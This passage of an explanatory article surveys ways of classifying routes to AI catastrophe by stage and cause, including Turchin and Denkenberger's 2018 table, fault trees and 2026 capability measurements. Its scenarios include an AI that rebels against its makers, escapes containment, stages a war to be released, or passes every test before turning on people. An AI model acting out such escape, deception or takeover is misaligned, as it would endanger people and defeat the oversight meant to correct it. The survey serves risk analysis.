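# Early-stage and late-stage pathways to catastrophe from artificial intelligence

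## What do "early-stage" and "late-stage" mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe at several points in its development. A system with one dangerous skill might cause one, for instance by finding flaws in the software that runs power generation and food production. A system that had just begun to improve itself might cause one while trying to escape from its developers. Or the catastrophe might come only after a far more capable system had taken control of the world. The main reason to sort these routes by stage is that they call for different precautions.

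*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), which shaped much of this subject, argued that the dangers of AI are far more diverse than public debate suggested. Turchin and Denkenberger thought two views dominated the field, which their conclusion called "AI as job-taker" and "AI that quickly takes over the world". The second is shortened below to "world-taker", a term that does not appear in their paper. The job-taker view holds that the main danger is AI replacing human labour, while the world-taker view holds that it is a superhuman system taking control of the world.

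They argued that both camps neglected the dangers in between, especially computer viruses with some AI in them and the first self-improving systems, which they called "young AI". They thought these dangers would arrive sooner than the others, and that the methods researchers were proposing for more advanced systems would not help against them. They also called many AI risks "orphaned", meaning that someone had once raised them in print but people no longer discussed them, because other risks were more fashionable or because rival groups of researchers had quarrelled.

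Turchin and Denkenberger did not support the charge with a count of publications or a survey of researchers, so it is best read as their informed impression. It would need revising today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, treats eight risks separately, including labour-market disruption, loss of control, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation. However, the charge was partly about where money and effort go, and a list of chapters is weak evidence of that.

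### The vocabulary

Narrow AI is capable in one domain but not across most domains. A chess program is the standard example, and it may beat every human player. Turchin and Denkenberger worried about similarly superhuman skill in domains such as finding software vulnerabilities or writing fraudulent emails.

"General AI" can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *International AI Safety Report* uses "general-purpose AI" for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, such as a language model that drafts contracts, writes code and translates poetry, even if it does some of these better than others. AGI is a higher standard. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define it as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, which would include most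 economically valuable work that people do remotely. They warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and that their own definitions describe only how they use the terms.

The difference between general-purpose AI and AGI matters because AI abilities do not improve evenly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the leading systems as "jagged" because they do well on expert-level questions in mathematics and science but can fail to count the objects in an image or recover from a basic error in a long task. A label like "human-level" fits such a system badly, since the system may be far better than most people at some tasks and worse than a child at others.

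Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) retells the usual illustration, an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system receives the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that converting the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory would serve the goal, and that it should stop anyone who tries to interfere.

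One proposed route to such a system is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. For example, a system might find a better way to train its successor, which might then find a refinement that the original had missed. Burden traces the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Turchin and Denkenberger expected humans to assist in the earliest steps of self-improvement, so there is no sharp line between an AI that speeds up its developers' research and one that has started to improve itself.

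Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is hard if it takes days to months and soft if it takes years. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that writers often also use these terms to imply how many projects are involved, with one AI racing ahead in a hard takeoff and many AIs developing side by side in a soft one. But speed and number can vary separately. If human-level systems appeared in January and superintelligent ones by March, the takeoff would be hard even if five companies went through it at the same time.

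A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder could be an AI or a government. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine the secret service of a nuclear superpower using narrow AI to get more out of the armed forces, information and money it already has. They add that this advantage would be much smaller than what a superintelligence could achieve, and that its holder might have to fight a war to use it.

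A singleton is one possible result of such an advantage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. A singleton could also arise without a conqueror if everyone came to accept the same self-enforcing moral code. In writing about AI, the word most often refers to an AI that has taken over, but the definition requires neither a machine nor a disaster. Bostrom saw an advantage in a singleton because it could end arms races. He also warned that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no rival state is left to overtake it or set a better example.

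Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a machine whose makers want it to make people happier and have it measure its success by counting smiles. Their aim is good, but they fail to convey it, and the machine covers the universe with printed smiles.

A system can also be aligned with the wrong person. A narrow AI that designs a pathogen at a terrorist's request does what its user intends, and aligning it better with that user would make matters worse. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that alignment cannot deal with early dangers is sound for cases like this. It is less convincing for young AI, where much of the danger comes from the system's own aims.

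### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm to humanity, up to and including extinction. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Turchin and Denkenberger use a third threshold, calling an outcome catastrophic if it "results in human extinction or the end of civilization", and they expressly set aside the wider class of existential risks.

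Suppose that an engineered pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, and that societies then recover. It would be far deadlier than either world war. It is a global catastrophe in the sense just given, but neither an existential catastrophe nor a catastrophe as the 2018 paper defines one. The thresholds sort other events differently again:

| Event | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Extinction or end of civilisation | Extinction |
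|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity; societies recover | Yes | No | No | No |
| Civilisation collapses everywhere; survivors rebuild it over centuries | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship closes off most of humanity's potential for good, without mass killing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2018 definition includes a collapse from which people recover, because it does not require the end of civilisation to be permanent. Read literally, it also excludes a dictatorship that never ends. It is therefore not simply a stricter version of "existential".

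Some of the several dozen scenarios that Turchin and Denkenberger count would not kill everyone. These scenarios include a worldwide computer-run dictatorship, and an AI that leaves for space and confines humans to Earth, where people go on living much as they do now. Their main table also includes technological unemployment, even though their introduction excludes it.

The choice of threshold also affects how the early stages compare with the late ones. Turchin and Denkenberger judged that an AI virus affecting only one domain, such as civilian infrastructure or home robots, would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe; that would take many viruses at once, or one that could get into almost every computerised system. Counting only extinction therefore rules out many early-stage pathways, some of which would remain if the death of a tenth of humanity also counted. Burden sets a high threshold,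 risks comparable in moral significance to human extinction or worse, and expects such risks to come more from more capable and general future systems than from present ones. Two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about which stage deserves more attention, because they have different outcomes in mind.

### Three senses of "early"

"Early" may refer to a date, a level of capability or a place in a chain of causes. Much of the literature uses date and capability interchangeably. Turchin and Denkenberger classify risks partly by the AI's power, which they say "correlates with time", and they use the correlation to estimate how long people have to prepare a defence. The correlation is reasonable as a rough generalisation, because weaker systems tend to come first, but it fails in several cases that matter to the argument.

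One of these is in their own paper, where they expected an attack by a narrow AI virus to do more damage the later it came, because the world would have more robots and internet-connected machines by then. If superintelligence were slow to arrive, the worst danger from low-capability AI might be decades away.

Weaker systems also remain in use after stronger ones appear. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. The public can therefore run models of a given capability without safeguards some time after a leading company reaches that capability behind its own safeguards. When the leading systems enter a new stage, the dangers of the previous one may only just be spreading. A hard takeoff would instead squeeze the early and late stages into the same few months, so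 the early stage would give almost no extra time to prepare.

Causal order can differ from both calendar time and stage of capability. Turchin and Denkenberger describe "sleeping" bugs, errors that an AI's first programmers make by accident and that appear only when the system has become immensely powerful, so an early cause leads to a catastrophe at a late stage of capability. They also describe a slow decline in which narrow AI and robots leave people with less and less to do, until after about a century humans resemble an endangered species. The AI in that scenario never becomes superintelligent, although the harm comes very late by the calendar. In another of their scenarios, a young AI hiding from its makers releases a narrow AI virus to cripple its opponents, so the last cause in the sequence is the simplest software involved.

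From here on, "early" refers to capability unless stated otherwise. An early-stage pathway is a route to catastrophe through AI that is not yet superintelligent and is either narrow or only starting to improve itself. A late-stage pathway is a route through AI that is superintelligent or already holds decisive power. The stage depends on the AI whose action or failure causes the harm, so the sleeping bug is late-stage, and the hidden young AI with its virus is early-stage.

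Some cases are close to the boundary. The general-purpose models of 2026 are neither narrow like a chess program nor superintelligent, and catastrophes that arise through them count as early-stage. A government that used narrow AI to dominate the world would have followed an early-stage pathway, because the government, not the AI, would hold the decisive power. If an AI with only human-level ability held that power itself, the pathway would be late-stage. Most current safety documents do not draw the lines this way. The Singapore Consensus, for example, deals mainly with general-purpose systems and excludes narrow ones such as self-driving cars from its scope, so the exclusion is not evidence that narrow AI is safe.

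The term "loss of control", which official documents now favour, does not separate early-stage from late-stage pathways either. It suggests a machine seizing power, which would be late-stage, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control because AI causes enough disruption, without any AI gaining the control they lost. A crippling failure of computerised infrastructure would fit that description, and narrow AI might be enough to cause it.

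## How does the stage-by-stage classification work, and does it still fit?

Turchin and Denkenberger classified AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose decisions or mistakes cause the harm. These two factors form the rows and columns of a table, and many of its cells contain an example.

Turchin and Denkenberger borrowed their picture of AI progress from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. In that picture, AI grows steadily more powerful until one system can improve itself. That system then quickly outperforms all others by many orders of magnitude and becomes a singleton. They treated this as a baseline, but allowed that events could go differently depending on how many AIs there are, how far the AIs cooperate and how fast they improve.

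### The stages

The first stage is narrow AI, which in 2018 included programs that played games or drove cars. Turchin and Denkenberger expected "robotic brains" to follow. These systems would have some command of language and other abilities, and might run cars, military drones or home robots, but like the earlier programs they would not improve themselves.

Young AI is more capable than most humans and already improves itself, but it is not yet superintelligent. Turchin and Denkenberger considered this stage the new element in their timeline. It begins with "seed AI", listed in their table as "human-level AI", which takes the first steps of self-improvement. The next step is the treacherous turn, Bostrom's name for the moment when an AI rebels against its creators. An AI that has rebelled but not yet escaped its creators' control is "jailed". One that has escaped into the internet but is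 still too weak to take over the Earth is "hidden". An AI might skip some of these steps, and the later ones might take anywhere from weeks to years.

The mature AI stage starts when the AI takes over. The AI is then a singleton, and in the very long run it may become "galactic" as it spreads through space.

The steps within young AI are events and places, although the rows are presented as levels of power. A jailed AI and a hidden AI could be the same program just before and just after an escape. Only the three broad stages are ordered by power, and even there mature AI differs from young AI partly in what it controls.

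### Who or what causes the harm

Torres had earlier separated errors from "terrors", the acts of people who want to kill everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger kept both categories and added a third for people who accept a small chance of an enormous disaster for personal gain. A scientist might run a dangerous experiment for fame, or the owners of a large AI company might put profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put the word "rational" in quotation marks when describing these people, because these people overlook how many others are taking similar risks. If a hundred laboratories each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent.

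Other columns concern the AI itself. It may have bugs, its goals may conflict with human values, it may misunderstand what its makers want, or it may faithfully serve a malicious organisation. Another column covers harm that arises between many agents, as in an arms race, where each side acts sensibly from its own point of view and the result is bad for everyone.

The remaining columns cover harm without any agency. Turchin and Denkenberger illustrate this with a 1963 story by Stanisław Lem, in which people ask an AI that only gives advice how to stop population growth. It recommends a toothpaste and, separately, a baldness treatment. These activate two genes that are dangerous only in combination. The AI has no wish to harm anyone and only searches for the best way to achieve the goal people gave it.

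The original table has eight rows and ten columns. The version below merges some of them and keeps one example where the original has several.

| Source of the harm | Narrow AI | Young AI | Mature AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Someone gives a robotic army a wrong command | – | – |
| Human malice | Terrorists use AI in dangerous biotechnology | – | – |
| Humans taking a "rational" risk | People adopt untested AI too early | – | – |
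| The AI's own errors | Ransomware improves itself | – | The AI halts |
| Conflict between AI and human aims | – | A jailed AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | An AI covers the universe with printed smiles |
| Many agents | AI causes mass unemployment | Robots replace humans | Two AIs fight a cold war |
| No agency | AI speeds up work on other weapons of mass destruction | Simulations without feelings replace humans | The AI ignores humanity |

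In the cell for narrow AI and human malice, a terrorist uses narrow AI to work out which viruses would do the most harm, then releases many of them at once. The AI gives a skill to someone who already intends harm, so a defence would have to keep the tools away from such people.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's computer until the victim pays. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a version that keeps its takings in cryptocurrency and pays people to install it on more machines and to write new abilities for it. It would therefore improve without being able to rewrite itself. They also say that narrow AI cannot improve itself, so this example fits its row only if paying people to improve the software does not count as self-improvement.

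The jailed AI might stage a nuclear war in the hope that its operators would release it to help them fight. Because the AI makes this plan itself, stricter rules for terrorists or careless programmers would do little to stop it.

In the cold war between two mature AIs, both might be benevolent, but one might care only about humans and the other about every living thing on Earth. Each could be perfectly aligned with its makers and still fight the other, so work on aligning a single system would not address the problem.

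Perhaps the oddest cell in the original is labelled "Other catastrophic risks are uncontrolled". It covers a world in which nobody builds a powerful AI in time, and humanity falls to something that such an AI could have prevented, such as a wave of engineered pandemics. This possibility is a reason for caution about banning or delaying AI, but it is not a pathway to catastrophe through AI.

### Why power and agency?

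Turchin and Denkenberger chose power because it roughly indicates how long people have to prepare, and agency because it shows whom a defence should address: scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. An arms race, for instance, calls for rules that bind all the competitors, because restraining only one would leave the others racing.

Classifying catastrophes by agency is difficult because most disasters have several causes. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged this, citing lax regulation, short-sighted managers, programmers' errors and operators' failures, but argued that most accidents still have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it.

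Their example shows how hard it can be to pick that contributor. They cite a fatal 2018 accident involving a self-driving Uber car as a case of human error, since the safety driver had not been watching the road. Later in the same discussion, they treat the car's poor recognition of pedestrians as the thing to fix. Both diagnoses are reasonable, but each puts the accident in a different column and leads to a different remedy. The columns are more useful for finding places to add a defence than for assigning each accident to a single category.

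An empty cell also does not mean that nothing can go wrong there, since Turchin and Denkenberger described the entries as "iconic examples". The original contains no example of human error, malice or risk-taking beyond the narrow stage, yet humans would presumably decide whether to switch on the first self-improving system and how much to test it first. A company that rushed such a system into use would be a clear case of "rational" risk-taking with young AI.

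### What they thought the table revealed

Building a table of this kind means considering combinations that nobody had thought to discuss. Turchin and Denkenberger said theirs helped identify several new risks, though elsewhere they more cautiously called the scenarios "new or underexplored". They singled out bioterrorists using narrow AI, viruses with some AI in them, threats from young AI, wars between AIs, and the halting of a mature AI on which everything else has come to depend.

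Halting is the least familiar of these. A singleton might stop because of a bug or because it has finished its task. It might also reason that no observation can prove any goal correct, conclude that its own goals are arbitrary, and stop acting. If it were running the world's infrastructure, the infrastructure would stop too. The classification rates this as improbable.

Their most ambitious claim was an estimate that the probability and seriousness of AI failures would peak between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the moment when an AI, or a group of AIs, gains global power. They expected the danger to fall afterwards because they thought late-stage halting was unlikely. They gave no figures for this estimate, and none can be derived from the table. It lists 12 examples for narrow AI, 6 for young AI and 8 for mature AI, but the number of ways something can happen is weak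 evidence of how likely it is.

The entry for unemployment is harder to defend, because their introduction excludes the subject from the paper's scope. They do describe how unemployment could lead to catastrophe. People who lose their work might feel worthless, and that feeling, combined with a basic income, might draw them to addictive entertainment or drugs that AI had helped to create. Birth rates and life expectancy would fall, and the human population would shrink.

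Turchin and Denkenberger could consistently exclude unemployment as an ordinary economic harm and include it as the first step in such a decline, but they never draw that distinction. It affects their complaint about the job-taker view. If unemployment is a mild risk, as their opening sentence says, then people who worry about jobs are focused on the wrong problem. But if it can start a slide towards extinction, those people may be right to focus on it and may only be failing to consider its later consequences.

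### From the 2015 map to the 2018 paper

Turchin had first drawn the stages as a map of AI failures, which he showed at a Moscow meetup in June 2015. The map already divided failures into those before self-improvement, those during takeoff and those after a takeover. But he called extinction before self-improvement unlikely, though he could imagine several ways it might happen.

The ideas Turchin explained at length in 2015 all concerned self-improving or mature systems. Two were about AIs that halt or come to doubt their own existence. Another came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought an AI would probably acquire bad goals before it could improve itself. People would then have a short time to notice the goals, because the AI could not yet hide them. Turchin replied that many goals are harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful and a trillion are merely pointless,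 but an AI that set out to make 10³⁰ would threaten everyone. A dangerous goal might therefore go unnoticed while the system was weak.

The emphasis had changed by May 2018, when *AI & Society* published Turchin and Denkenberger's paper. Narrow AI now had a long section of its own, which covered viruses that attack infrastructure, failures in the control of nuclear weapons, and computerised dictatorship. The summary no longer included the word "unlikely", and the conclusion called the neglect of narrow AI viruses and young AI "especially worrying".

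They did not explain the change, but three things may have contributed. The 2015 map was about human extinction, whereas the paper also counted the end of civilisation, which narrow AI could bring about more easily. The paper's section on narrow AI also refers to striking events that happened after the map was made, including the WannaCry and Petya ransomware epidemics of 2017 and the wide circulation that year of a video about small killer drones. Finally, Turchin had gained a co-author who had worked on how to feed people if industry stopped, the kind of disaster that an infrastructure failure would cause.

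The missing "unlikely" shows at most that Turchin and Denkenberger had come to take the early stages more seriously. They left the relative probability of the different risks to future work, so none of this is evidence that early catastrophes had become more probable.

### Does AI still advance along one line?

The scheme works best when a system that is advanced in one respect is advanced in most. The systems of 2018 fit that description reasonably well, since they were narrow and did not improve themselves. The leading models of 2026 are general-purpose, and their abilities are so uneven that it is hard to say which row they belong in.

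The unevenness appears even within a single line of work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI measured how well its coding agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, did as research assistants. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor the training of a model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, but in only 25 per cent of assignments to write the software that runs a finished model. They succeeded in 35 per cent of assignments to launch a training run, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). A human researcher who can reliably monitor a training run can normally start one too.

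These are the company's own estimates, and they cover work that its researchers chose to delegate. If researchers avoid delegating what the agents do worst, the unevenness may be greater than the figures show.

The "time horizon", developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a popular way to measure AI progress on one scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave AI models tasks of known length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a two-hour task.

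The horizon has grown very quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leader at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

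But Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. The best models were also close to solving the whole set, which makes it hard to tell how much stronger one is than another.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on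 work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take years to learn the right answer.

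The time horizon is also an uneven measure of power. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human working time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

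Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of extra heat. Turchin and Denkenberger could accept this and still keep their stages, because putting systems in order does not require equal steps. Their reason for the power axis, to estimate how long people have to prepare, would be harder to defend, because that estimate depends on how fast AI is approaching the next stage, which cannot be worked out from the order alone.

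### Where today's models belong

Turchin and Denkenberger defined young AI as AI that is above the level of most humans, improves itself and must fight for its own survival. They expected these properties to arrive at about the same time. In 2026 the leading models exceed most people at some tasks but not others, and they help to build their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported an estimate, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because its researchers used AI as an assistant. This resembles the earliest form of seed AI, which Turchin and Denkenberger expected to have human help, but it does not show that the models meet the rest of the definition of young AI.

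In their 2018 paper, Turchin and Denkenberger partly accounted for such systems. They discussed human-level AI that does not improve itself, including a version built from existing methods such as neural networks, and said that many of its risks would resemble those of narrow AI. However, they put that discussion among the risks of narrow AI and gave such systems no row in the table.

General-purpose models are a more serious problem for the classification because one model can belong in several rows at once. Suppose a company releases a model for anyone to download and also uses it to help design the next one. If a terrorist asks a downloaded copy for help with a pathogen, that danger belongs in the row for narrow AI, while the company's own copy has some features of a seed AI. Nobody could deal with the first danger before facing the second, because both are present at the same time. The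 rows still distinguish kinds of danger, but they no longer mark separate periods.

The broad order of the stages is better supported. An AI cannot rule the Earth before it has the means to take it over, and none of the systems described here is close to being the singleton in the table.

### The dates

Turchin and Denkenberger took most of their dates from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, and said that predicting the exact timing of each risk was beyond the paper's scope. They thought robotic brains might appear as early as 2024 and gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2061. In their table, they put the singleton at 2100.

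The forecast for robotic brains was partly right. Waymo's driverless taxis carried paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco in 2024. But fluent language did not depend on progress in robotics, and it appeared first in models without bodies.

The later dates fit badly with the rest of the scheme. There are 39 years between 2061 and 2100, yet Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that an AI might go from seed to takeover in weeks to years. Part of the mismatch may arise because 2061 is a median and they attached no probability to 2100. Even so, a reader who took the table at face value would expect much more time to respond to young AI than the text implies.

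People still disagree about whether 2061 was far too late. About a tenth of the researchers in the survey had expected human-level AI as early as 2023, and that year passed without an AI that outperformed people at every task. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi interprets METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of very rapid progress. Full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, according to an extrapolation that the commentary calls naive.

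In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that these forecasts rely too heavily on benchmarks. Tasks that a computer can mark tend to be tidier than real work, and data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter task horizons. He argues that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

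OpenAI's other figures give Naam some support. If a 12-hour horizon carried over to everyday research, a model with that horizon should complete well over half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of such tasks in October, eight months after Opus 4.6 appeared. The comparison is rough, because the models came from different companies and the tasks were different. The low completion rate favours Naam, but its rapid rise supports him less: TechRadar reported that the same agents had completed only 23 per cent in March. According to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may come from changes in what its researchers delegate.

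Naam objects to forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but his objection does not support the 2018 timetable. A government that had used that timetable to decide when to prepare for self-improving AI might have planned for the 2060s. Yet AI was already speeding up AI development in 2026, even if people still directed the work.

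## What other ways are there to sort the pathways?

Turchin and Denkenberger sorted AI catastrophes by the AI's power and by who or what causes the harm. Other writers have sorted mostly the same catastrophes by when a system becomes dangerous, by which conditions must all be present, or by whether the harm happens all at once or builds up gradually.

Suppose a hostile group uses a general-purpose AI model to find flaws in the software that controls electricity grids and to write malware that exploits them. Grids then fail in several countries on the same day. This early-stage pathway belongs under narrow AI and human malice in the 2018 table.

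### When a system becomes dangerous

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, wanted to know how an AI comes to be dangerous, and whether this happens before or after deployment, when people start using it. Deployment is a moment in the life of one system, so a very simple AI and a very advanced one can both become dangerous "before" it. Combining the two periods with four causes gave him eight cells:

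| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Someone designs a computer virus with AI in it | Developers give a system goals that conflict with human values | People run an AI they found in an extraterrestrial signal | A self-improving AI develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | Hackers take over a safe system | A system mishears a command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept a system friendly | A superhuman AI passes every test, then turns on people |

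Yampolskiy thought deliberate design was the most dangerous cause, because someone who wants a harmful AI can build in any of the other faults. He added that people who dismiss AI risk as a side effect that may never appear have no answer to a system whose makers want it to do harm.

The grid attack belongs in the first column, but its row depends on which program is being classified. The malicious software was dangerous as soon as the group wrote it, while the model that helped them may have been harmless until they gave it the task. This affects the defence, because a company can watch for suspicious requests only if the attackers use a model it runs for customers, rather than one they trained themselves.

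The matrix does not cover the size of the harm, so an hour-long blackout and a year-long one fit the same cell. The division by timing also works poorly for self-improving AI, as Yampolskiy acknowledged, because such a system keeps changing whether or not anyone has deployed it. He suggested dividing the timing for these systems into before and after they reach human-level intelligence, which is close to sorting them by stage.

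His matrix has still influenced later work. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review and database of published AI risks, used it as the starting point for its classification of causes.

### Which conditions must hold together

Engineers often draw a fault tree to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. They put the disaster at the top and, below it, the events that could combine to produce it. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* for a superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement and seizes control from humanity.

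Barrett and Baum identified six conditions for a catastrophe of this kind. Such a superintelligence must be possible, someone must build the first self-improving AI, and containment must fail. Humans must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on its unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum joined these conditions with an AND gate, which means all six must hold. Lower down they used OR gates, where one event is enough. For example, the first self-improving AI could have a new design or be a detailed copy of a human brain.

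For two independent events A and B, the gates combine probabilities as follows:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, so the numbers below are invented. If each of the six conditions had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1.6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be about 53 per cent. A long list of conditions is therefore reassuring only if some of them are unlikely.

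The grid attack does not appear in their tree because it involves no superintelligence, but a separate tree is easy to draw. Suppose a long blackout in several countries requires working malicious software, a way into the grids, and a failure to restore power within weeks. The group could get the software by tricking a company's model, with a 10 per cent chance of success, or by using a downloaded model without safeguards, with a 20 per cent chance. The OR gate gives a 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent, chance of getting the software. If the chance of getting into the grids is 25 per cent and the chance of failing to restore power within weeks is 20 per cent, the AND gate gives a 0.28 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1.4 per cent, chance of the blackout.

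The total would fall to 1 per cent if the company made its model impossible to trick, and to 0.7 per cent if the grid operators halved the chance of slow restoration. The second precaution helps more because the attackers can get software elsewhere, but they succeed only if the operators are slow. Different numbers could reverse this result, but a tree lets us compare a precaution in an AI laboratory with one in a power station.

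The formulas can give the wrong answer when events share a cause. If the software had an independent 25 per cent chance of getting into each of three grids, its chance of getting into all three would be 1.6 per cent. If all three used the same faulty controller, that chance could be close to 25 per cent. A joint blackout would then be about sixteen times as likely, even though each grid on its own would be no less safe.

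Barrett and Baum were unsure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate for some of the conditions. An AI's goals might be safe if its developers took the right measures either before takeoff or during it, so the goals would be unsafe only if both sets of measures failed. But if safety required both sets, one failure would be enough to make the goals unsafe. If the two sets had failure rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the chance of unsafe goals would be 6 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. Barrett and Baum labelled such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability.

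### Which step goes wrong, and who is responsible

Another scheme sorts the pathways by whether they begin during AI's training, its deployment, or its diffusion through the economy and public life. Training can produce a misaligned system. Once a system is deployed, people can misuse it even if it is well aligned. Diffusion brings systemic risks, which come from the combined behaviour of many people and machines, even if nobody intends harm. Competition can make all three kinds of risk worse, for instance by pushing companies to shorten their tests before a release.

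Under this scheme, the grid attack is misuse after deployment. But an AI agent might cause the same blackout if someone told it to test one company's defences and it attacked the grids on its own initiative. That would be misalignment, and the fault would have arisen in training. The blackout might also happen because operators in several countries relied on one AI service to balance supply and demand and the service failed, which would be a systemic risk. The people affected could not tell these cases apart, but each needs a different remedy.

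Harms may not occur in the order of the three steps. A terrorist may do damage with a weak model years before anyone trains a misaligned model powerful enough to be dangerous. Deployment may also have no clear end, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also distinguishes misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but sorts them by who or what is most responsible. It then ranks harms by severity. A regional power cut is a local harm, while malicious software that cripples a country's critical infrastructure can be catastrophic. The paper roughly defines a catastrophe as affecting a tenth of the world's population. If "affecting" includes everyone who loses power, a one-day blackout across countries with 800 million people would meet that definition, even if nearly everyone was back to normal the next morning.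 The scale needs some measure of how badly people suffer and for how long.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses similar groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) has four: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as, respectively, intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These are close to Yampolskiy's four columns, but his "environment" contained cosmic rays and alien signals, whereas in the *Overview* it is the pressure that competition puts on companies and armies.

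Their scheme helps identify causes beyond the attackers. The group that disabled the grids is an obvious case of malicious use. But it may have stolen the model from a company with poor security, which is an organisational failure, or the company may have released the model too soon because a rival was about to release one. Imprisoning the attackers would fix neither problem. The category of rogue AIs is less clear-cut, because Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the problem of controlling technology more intelligent than people. That definition combines a cause, loss of control, with a stage, AI more intelligent than people, although an AI could escape control well before that stage.

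Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids having to choose one category by describing each risk in seven ways:

- Intent: does someone mean to cause harm?
- Competency: does the AI cause harm by succeeding at a task or by failing?
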